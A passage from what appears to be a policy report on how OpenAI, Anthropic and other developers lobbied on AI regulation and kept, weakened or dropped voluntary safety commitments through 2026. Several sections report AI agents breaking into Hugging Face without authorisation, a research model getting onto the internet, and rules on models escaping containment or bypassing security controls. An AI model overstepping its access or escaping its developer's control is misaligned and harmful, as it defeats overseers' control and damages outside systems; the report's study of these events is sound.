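| Evaluators | Independent of the developer; licensing, government ratings and random assignment as options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Stopping a model | Several options, from fines and bans on new releases to limits on models already in use, with court approval as a possible safeguard | Only a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
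| State law | Overridden only by a federal regime as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Escaped models | Reported if they cause death or injury, or deceive the developer in a dangerous way | Reported if they break containment and get into outside systems |

Under the draft, a judge could halt a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

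Cimino said that Anthropic had taken those thresholds from California law. But California uses them to define which risks a developer must plan for, while the draft uses them to determine how severe and how imminent a disaster must be before a judge can act. A threshold of fifty deaths is fairly inclusive for planning, but it makes an emergency order hard to obtain.

#### The critics and a partial supporter

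Hashim reports that the judge would have to decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Calvin therefore thought it would make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. States were already trying to use their power to block models. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a post saying that eight states were suing OpenAI to stop it testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

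Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, so by Anthropic's own reasoning in June, it should not have overridden any state law. His objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic had made preemption conditional on the strongest measures it proposed, and the draft left out several of them. The judge's role alone does not contradict Anthropic's position, since the company had listed court approval among its options.

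Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Bullock's best argument for the weaker emergency power, that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust the president to use a stronger one responsibly. But Bullock thought it "kind of wild" that the government would not license the auditors, since unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

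Anthropic had particular reason to worry about the president. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Hashim and thezvi both think this explains Anthropic's draft law. If they are right, the company was trying to prevent arbitrary orders as well as strict rules, though it may also sincerely fear its own technology.

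Cimino said that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation elsewhere, so a draft written to pass would have to include such limits. He also said that the company would revise the preemption clause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). His political explanation is plausible, but it explains the preemption clause better than it explains why auditors would certify themselves.

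The draft mostly favoured Anthropic where the company's interests conflicted with public safety. The main exceptions were two provisions that would have burdened Anthropic itself, both responses to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. One would have made developers report such escapes, and the other would have let a judge halt a model that a company was using only internally.

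#### The November proposals

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his proposals, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the law could block training as well as release. States could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that evaluators working inside companies would have "employee-like access".

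Anthropic made its concession on state law eleven days after Representative Lori Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand, and less than four weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By then it was probably going to lose on this point anyway, so the concession is weak evidence of its motives, although Cimino had promised changes to the preemption clause before the election.

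Amodei's proposed waiting period is more telling because it goes beyond what Congress was about to impose. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Trahan's outline would only require disclosure and audits for systems used in this way. A compulsory wait would slow the work that developers' future products depend on. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. Choosing a shorter wait for itself could be a sign of hypocrisy, but it would also make sense if the company thinks a long wait is worthwhile only if its competitors wait too.

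Critics on both sides remained unimpressed by Amodei's proposals. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. His view is compatible with thinking the risk is large and reducible, but hardly with being certain of disaster.

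Investors are another possible influence. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier that month, after warning buyers that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The shares rose 5% on the day Amodei published his essay. One day's rise in a volatile month is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders were alarmed. An analysis from Fudan University interprets an essay that Amodei published in June as advertising the company's early compliance to investors. If investors do think that Anthropic has already covered the costs of complying with regulation and its competitors have not, they have a financial reason to support its public position.

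One report from that autumn could have helped to separate these motives. In a headline, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a claim from Punchbowl's unnamed sources that disagreements with Anthropic were holding up a bipartisan Senate bill. The headline did not include what the disagreements were about, so Anthropic might have wanted a stronger bill, a weaker one or one that differed in some other way.

### OpenAI's change of position

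In April 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have limited AI developers' liability for "critical harms", as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports. These harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The limit would have applied only to developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

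A developer that was merely careless could therefore have escaped liability for the largest disasters. In return, it would have published documents that OpenAI largely published already. Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for OpenAI, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would also have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law. All of this fits a wish to head off other rules. A manager who feared a catastrophe might still support such a bill, perhaps to make the reports compulsory, but it would be strange for them to choose it first.

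OpenAI's position had changed by the summer. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes as a way to write the states' frontier laws into federal law. One of those laws was SB 315, on outside audits, which the Illinois governor had not yet signed. On 15 July Lehane praised the states for agreeing on common safeguards.

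Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. This became public only after Lehane's statement. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI as wanting companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls". OpenAI also wanted stronger security to stop models getting around a company's internal controls.

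Lehane's call for mandatory national rules and the endorsement of four California bills followed on 9 September. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal and reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills. Lehane's stated reason for reconsidering them was "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He also wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which goes further than a company would if it only wanted to stop states from acting.

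The break-in explains why OpenAI asked in August for rules on monitoring models under test and on keeping them out of other companies' systems, since its own controls had failed there. But the June blueprint came before the break-in, so the break-in at most sped up a change that had already begun and added some specific proposals to it.

OpenAI came under other pressures at nearly the same time. Early in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had jolted some lawmakers and that three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were preparing a safety bill. OpenAI had recently had an accident, employees across the industry were anxious, and Congress might act without OpenAI. The company was also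 already paying for safeguards that it wanted its competitors to adopt. OpenAI said that more capable models had changed its mind, and that explanation fits the timing as well as any of these pressures do.

Later in September Lehane supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the auditor would judge whether a company's precautions are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is a larger concession than supporting SB 53, because an outsider would judge the precautions themselves. It counts against the view that developers accept only rules that leave them in control. However, OpenAI did not endorse the rest of the bill, which would also let an official stop a model in an emergency.

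### Whether the rules would build a moat

Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance by raising costs for smaller firms. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, made the same argument to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's August request. He said smaller developers would need more staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews, but added that the safeguards might also be necessary.

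OpenAI used a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says that federal requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not restrict open models. Anthropic's framework would not affect small start-ups either, because it exempts any company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research.

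The charge is more serious for companies just above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that audits, security staff and reports cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. Anthropic's framework would also cover a newcomer with no sales if it spent more than $1 billion on research, so the companies best placed to challenge the leaders would bear these costs before they had any customers.

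Monitoring is different because the computing it requires grows with use. If a challenger had the same computing overhead as OpenAI, roughly a fifth, monitoring would burden it no more than it burdens OpenAI. OpenAI's advantage would be that it has already done most of the engineering, which a challenger would still have to start.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic writes that training a dangerous model may come to take less computation, and suggests that the law might then look at a model's capabilities as well as its training. Lehane also wants requirements based on capability. That is sensible for safety, since small companies can also make dangerous models. But if dangerous models became cheaper to train, smaller companies that are exempt now could come under the rules in five years.

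Several of Anthropic's proposals would do little to protect it from competitors. Auditors who compete on price and certify themselves would not be much of an obstacle to a well-funded rival, so critics cannot easily claim both that the October draft required weak audits and that it was meant to shut out competitors with expensive ones. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading companies most. If it applied only to the most capable models, a company a few months behind could keep using its own model for research while the leader waited.

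Amodei's requests about China fit the charge much better. He wants the government to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese users from accessing data centres remotely, and act against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These measures would handicap some of Anthropic's competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. He argues that a bigger American lead would give developers time to be careful. Export controls are therefore a good example of Yandle's coalition, because the commercial motive and the safety argument support the same policy.

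### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The texts most clearly support the explanation that developers ask for regulation to head off other rules. OpenAI backed limits on liability in April, and Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state disclosure and audit laws and taken away states' power to suspend models. Neither provision by itself makes a catastrophe less likely. The explanation that developers want to raise rivals' costs has the weakest support in general, because both companies asked for exemptions that protect most of their competitors. It remains plausible for export controls.

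It is much harder to tell whether a company asks for regulation because it believes in the risk or because it already bears the cost of safeguards. A company will usually adopt safeguards first and then ask that its rivals do the same, whether it fears a catastrophe or dislikes paying for safeguards alone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. But that does not show why companies adopted those practices.

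The influence of staff and investors is similarly hard to isolate. Employees who threaten to resign over safety may work for managers who share their fears, and the two groups don't normally publish their arguments with each other. Internal documents could help, as the letter from DuPont's chairman does by showing what the company was telling senators days before it changed course.

The best public test of a developer's motives would be whether it backs a costly rule that it does not yet follow, that gives it no advantage over its rivals and that Congress would not pass without its help. Amodei's waiting period comes closest, but it is easy to propose in an essay and no bill contains it. Commercial explanations would look much weaker if Anthropic used money and political favours to get a 60-day wait into law while its own models were ahead, and much stronger if it dropped the idea once legislators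 began to write the clause.

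## Voluntary commitments: which were kept, weakened or dropped

Since 2023, most large AI developers have promised to limit themselves without waiting for Congress. Many of those promises are now old enough to check, but checking them is hard because the promised work mostly happens inside the company, and because a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment it would otherwise break.

### The White House commitments of 2023

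In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights of unreleased models and report publicly on what their models could do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points).

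The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across the three questions Wang and colleagues asked about it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a zero does not prove that the company broke it. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. Companies can also have good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of how a company watches its staff would help a disloyal employee. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a missing safety report is fairly good evidence of a breach, but a missing description of server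 security is not.

The commitments were also narrow. The first seven companies applied them only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available, and the September group only to models more powerful than their own best. A company that never built such a model had little to comply with, and some signatories hardly develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

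The scores may also be too high because a company could earn a point by describing a practice, without any outsider confirming the description. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for instance, had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently because of them.

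### Seoul and the chemical industry

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier for outsiders to check. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Companies have a fairly good record of publishing safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Not all were on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

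Stelling and colleagues scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were much stricter than the companies' promises in Seoul, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke them. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not doing things a rival already did. Most companies also hadn't specified which capabilities would make them pause development, which leaves little content in the promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous.

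The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. Its main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the programme's codes of practice, but in its early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and those that didn't faced no real penalty. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of production. Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. They had also tended to pollute more than their peers before joining, so some may have joined mainly to improve their reputations.

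King and Lenox could measure pollution because American law required factories to report it. Nobody has comparable figures on how dangerous each AI company's conduct is, so Wang and colleagues had to score publications. AI signatories also differ from the chemical companies in that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, took the top six places in the White House study. They may have been more careful, or large developers may just publish more.

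### When a rival's conduct can lower the standard

The clearest competitor clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It concerns models with "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, or "Critical" ones, which create a new kind of threat. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area on four conditions:

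1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
2. It judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The second condition becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's model may add little to the danger. The fourth condition stops OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could drop to 41% and still meet the fourth condition. The second condition might prevent this if OpenAI had many more users than the rival,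 but OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met.

The first condition is harder to meet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in late 2026 that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot tell how careful its rivals are, it cannot rigorously confirm that they are careless, so its safeguards should stay in place.

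Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI did not commit to publicly acknowledging when it does this. A careless rival could therefore influence a release without OpenAI ever invoking the clause.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser clause, without conditions like OpenAI's. Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

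Meta built the comparison with rivals into the threshold in its framework of the same month. It said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival had released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model would no longer do so uniquely, so the threshold could rise without any change to the framework's wording.

xAI relied on fixed numbers in its policy of August 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. Fixed limits don't slip when rivals do, but they can be very lenient. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

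### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's best-known promise, first made in September 2023, was to stop training or deploying more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, well before the promise was dropped, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

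Anthropic also relaxed several rules that supported the promise. It had committed to evaluating its models every three months. In its first year it missed a deadline by three days, as it disclosed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. It then extended the interval to six months, and its reason, that a tight schedule produced rushed tests, is plausible. But Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule.

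In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise that, before it built models needing one level of safeguards, it would define the tests for the next level. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard protects models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that people seeking such weapons were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. It made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

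#### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans for the most advanced systems, those that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states, or the company's own chief executive, could not use such a system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematically check its models' behaviour and publish reports on the results. These plans are substantial,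 but Anthropic could complete all of them and still not meet its own recommendation.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the risks in a report are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors.

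What remains of the promise to delay is in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and delay until it can |
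| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix omits the situation that seems most likely, in which three developers are a month apart and one of them is careless. The first row does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay, although this is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Even when the first row applies, the delay could end because waiting gives rivals time to catch up.

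OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it doesn't know how careful its rivals are, whereas Anthropic, in the same position, would lack the strong evidence that would require it to delay.

Both duties to delay cover only models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. They would not apply to a model that could help experts design a new pandemic germ but lacked that ability. Anthropic still plans safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model, but it no longer promises to hold the model back if those safeguards prove inadequate.

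#### Later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. After readers questioned the new wording, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause, and would "strongly consider" pausing, in situations the appendix did not cover. In version 3.2, it strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

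Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, added one commitment and weakened another. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report. In February, it had promised to show the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must show that report to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect sensitive information.

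Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research, which determines when the duties to delay apply. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, progress would continue at its old pace, and under version 3.4 Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives little sign of that. But a developer could then have tools powerful enough to double the speed of research without having to take the precautions meant for them.

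### The argument over dropping the promise

Anthropic defends the change as a response to the collective-action problem. In the earlier two-firm example, a company that was careful alone lost money. Anthropic argues that the public would lose too, because if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It concedes that this has not happened yet.

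The argument gives more reason to doubt that a lone pause would achieve much than to think that it would make things worse. In Gan's model of the AI race, a lone slowdown reduces the total risk a little. A lone pause would be harmful only if Anthropic's safety research and influence were worth more than that reduction. They might be, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in thinking so.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, cautiously welcomed the change. Its paper *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. This is a good argument, because under the old policy Anthropic also judged whether its own safeguards were adequate, and a company facing a ruinous pause would be tempted to decide that they were. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model poses a significant risk and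 release it anyway, but the public at least learns about the risk. GovAI also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Critics argue that if a company drops a promise once it becomes burdensome, the promise never constrained the company. The timing of Anthropic's change supports their argument. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its safety policy's thresholds for automated AI research, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later, it removed the promise that would have applied if its safeguards for more capable models were not ready. The removal looks worse because Anthropic and other companies had promised in the Seoul agreement not to develop models whose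 risks they could not control.

Anthropic's promise to pause did have some effect. The company had to have ASL-3 safeguards ready before it could release models that needed them, and it says the policy led teams to do work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. A deadline can get people to prepare even if the company would not have gone through with a pause. But the promise failed as insurance, because a pause was supposed to protect the public when stopping would be expensive.

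Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi was less impressed, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That is a fair summary of the record. A promise would have been useful because, without one, outsiders have to guess which Anthropic will do next.

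### What happened to OpenAI's promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team dissolved in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI continued other safety research, and outsiders could not see how it allocated its computing power. But the promise would have become easier to keep as the company grew, because if its computing power increased tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2% of the new one.

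OpenAI and Google were also late with some of the model reports they had promised the White House. In early 2025, OpenAI released its deep research agent and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, each about three weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitment covered significant new models but set no deadline, so the companies could argue that they had not broken it. But a safety report is much less useful to customers and critics once millions of people are using the model.

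In April 2025 OpenAI changed its rule for releasing dangerous models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI rated that risk after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could qualify if its safeguards were good enough. Under the new rule, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements for this. But the company now has more room for judgement, because it no longer has to give the model an acceptable rating on a fixed scale.

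The same update removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society must deal with much of the problem but denied that this excused OpenAI. The 2023 framework had defined catastrophe in a similar way and still included persuasion, so the definition alone does not explain the change.

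OpenAI retained a promise to stop developing any model that reached a Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it began rewriting the framework containing that promise after its Astra model neared the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level, so a rewrite did not itself break the promise. But a developer that decides which safeguards are adequate while a valuable model is on hold has a strong reason to choose a standard it can already meet.

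OpenAI has since adopted new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release, and that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live access to the internet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety evidence before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It describes a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep these practices when a rival is ahead.

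### Which promises lasted

The table compares eleven promises. The ratings for cost and visibility are rough judgements. Anthropic has the most rows partly because it publishes a detailed list of its changes.

| Promise | Outcome | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for controlling advanced AI (2023) | Dropped by 2024 | High | No |
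| OpenAI and Google: public reports on significant new models (2023) | Weakened: some came weeks late | Low | Yes |
| OpenAI: no releases above "medium" risk (2023) | Weakened in 2025 | High | Partly |
| OpenAI: track persuasion as a catastrophic risk (2023) | Dropped in 2025 | Moderate | Yes |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate (2023) | Dropped in 2026 | Very high | Partly |
| Anthropic: define tests for the next safeguard level early (2023) | Dropped in 2025 | Moderate | Yes |
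| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for models that need them (2023) | Kept from 2025, after Anthropic narrowed them | Moderate | Partly |
| Anthropic: sabotage risk reports on models clearly beyond Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Kept for Opus 4.6 | Low | Yes |
| Anthropic: unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff (February 2026) | Weakened in July 2026 | Low | No |
| Anthropic: an internal method for finding ways around safeguards that at least matches its bug bounties, by January 2027 (February 2026) | Kept, almost three months early | Moderate | Partly |
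| Anthropic: outside evaluators working inside the company (September 2026) | Kept so far | Moderate | Yes |

The red-teaming result comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic itself compared its automated system with bug bounties, in which it had paid outsiders to get past its protections against biological weapons.

The companies kept none of the three most expensive promises in full, but they also weakened two of the three cheapest, so a low cost did not mean a promise would be kept. Publishing a safety report late saves little money. The delays more likely happened because staff were rushing to release a product and nobody with enough authority made them wait.

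Older promises also fared worse, with only one of the seven from 2023 surviving, compared with three of the four made later. Companies may have learned to promise things they can deliver, but they have also had less time to weaken or drop the newer promises. Some promises are easier to keep because they end. Anthropic could finish its red-teaming project, whereas a promise to pause could constrain the company for as long as it builds models.

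Companies abandoned most of the promises that outsiders could check, but visibility seems to have affected how they did it. OpenAI's promise of computing power was hard to check, and the company apparently just failed to deliver it. When a promise was part of a published framework, OpenAI and Anthropic usually rewrote the text and gave a reason. This is more honest and gives critics a stated reason to dispute, but it still removes the safeguard.

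#### Matching by rivals

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. thezvi worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

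Some evidence supports Amodei's view. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But companies may also copy exceptions. Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals appeared in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar clauses by April 2025, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's led to the others.

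Anthropic dropped the most important promise, to stop developing a sufficiently dangerous model, even though OpenAI and Meta had both made similar promises in 2025. It presumably doubted that they would keep theirs. If so, matching promises help only when companies can check each other's conduct.

#### Legal force

These examples don't show whether the promises would have lasted if they had been legally binding, because no law required the companies to leave them unchanged. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than eight weeks later. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, though Anthropic gave a different reason for the change.

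Companies can also keep promises that go beyond the law out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. It said the document applies the "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that current law doesn't require. If California treats only the compliance document as a company's framework, OpenAI could abandon those extra practices without breaking SB 53. The attorney general could argue that any published safety policy counts, but no court has ruled on this.

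## Pauses, cancelled releases and refusals in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Later that year, Anthropic and two of its rivals still stopped work or held back models, though no law required it. Such episodes are better evidence than a written policy of what a developer will give up. The strength of that evidence depends on why the company stopped, for how long, and whether its rivals kept going.

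### Work that developers stopped themselves

| Developer | What it stopped | What preceded this | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (August) | Some reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI (September) | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
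| OpenAI (September) | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Release shelved |
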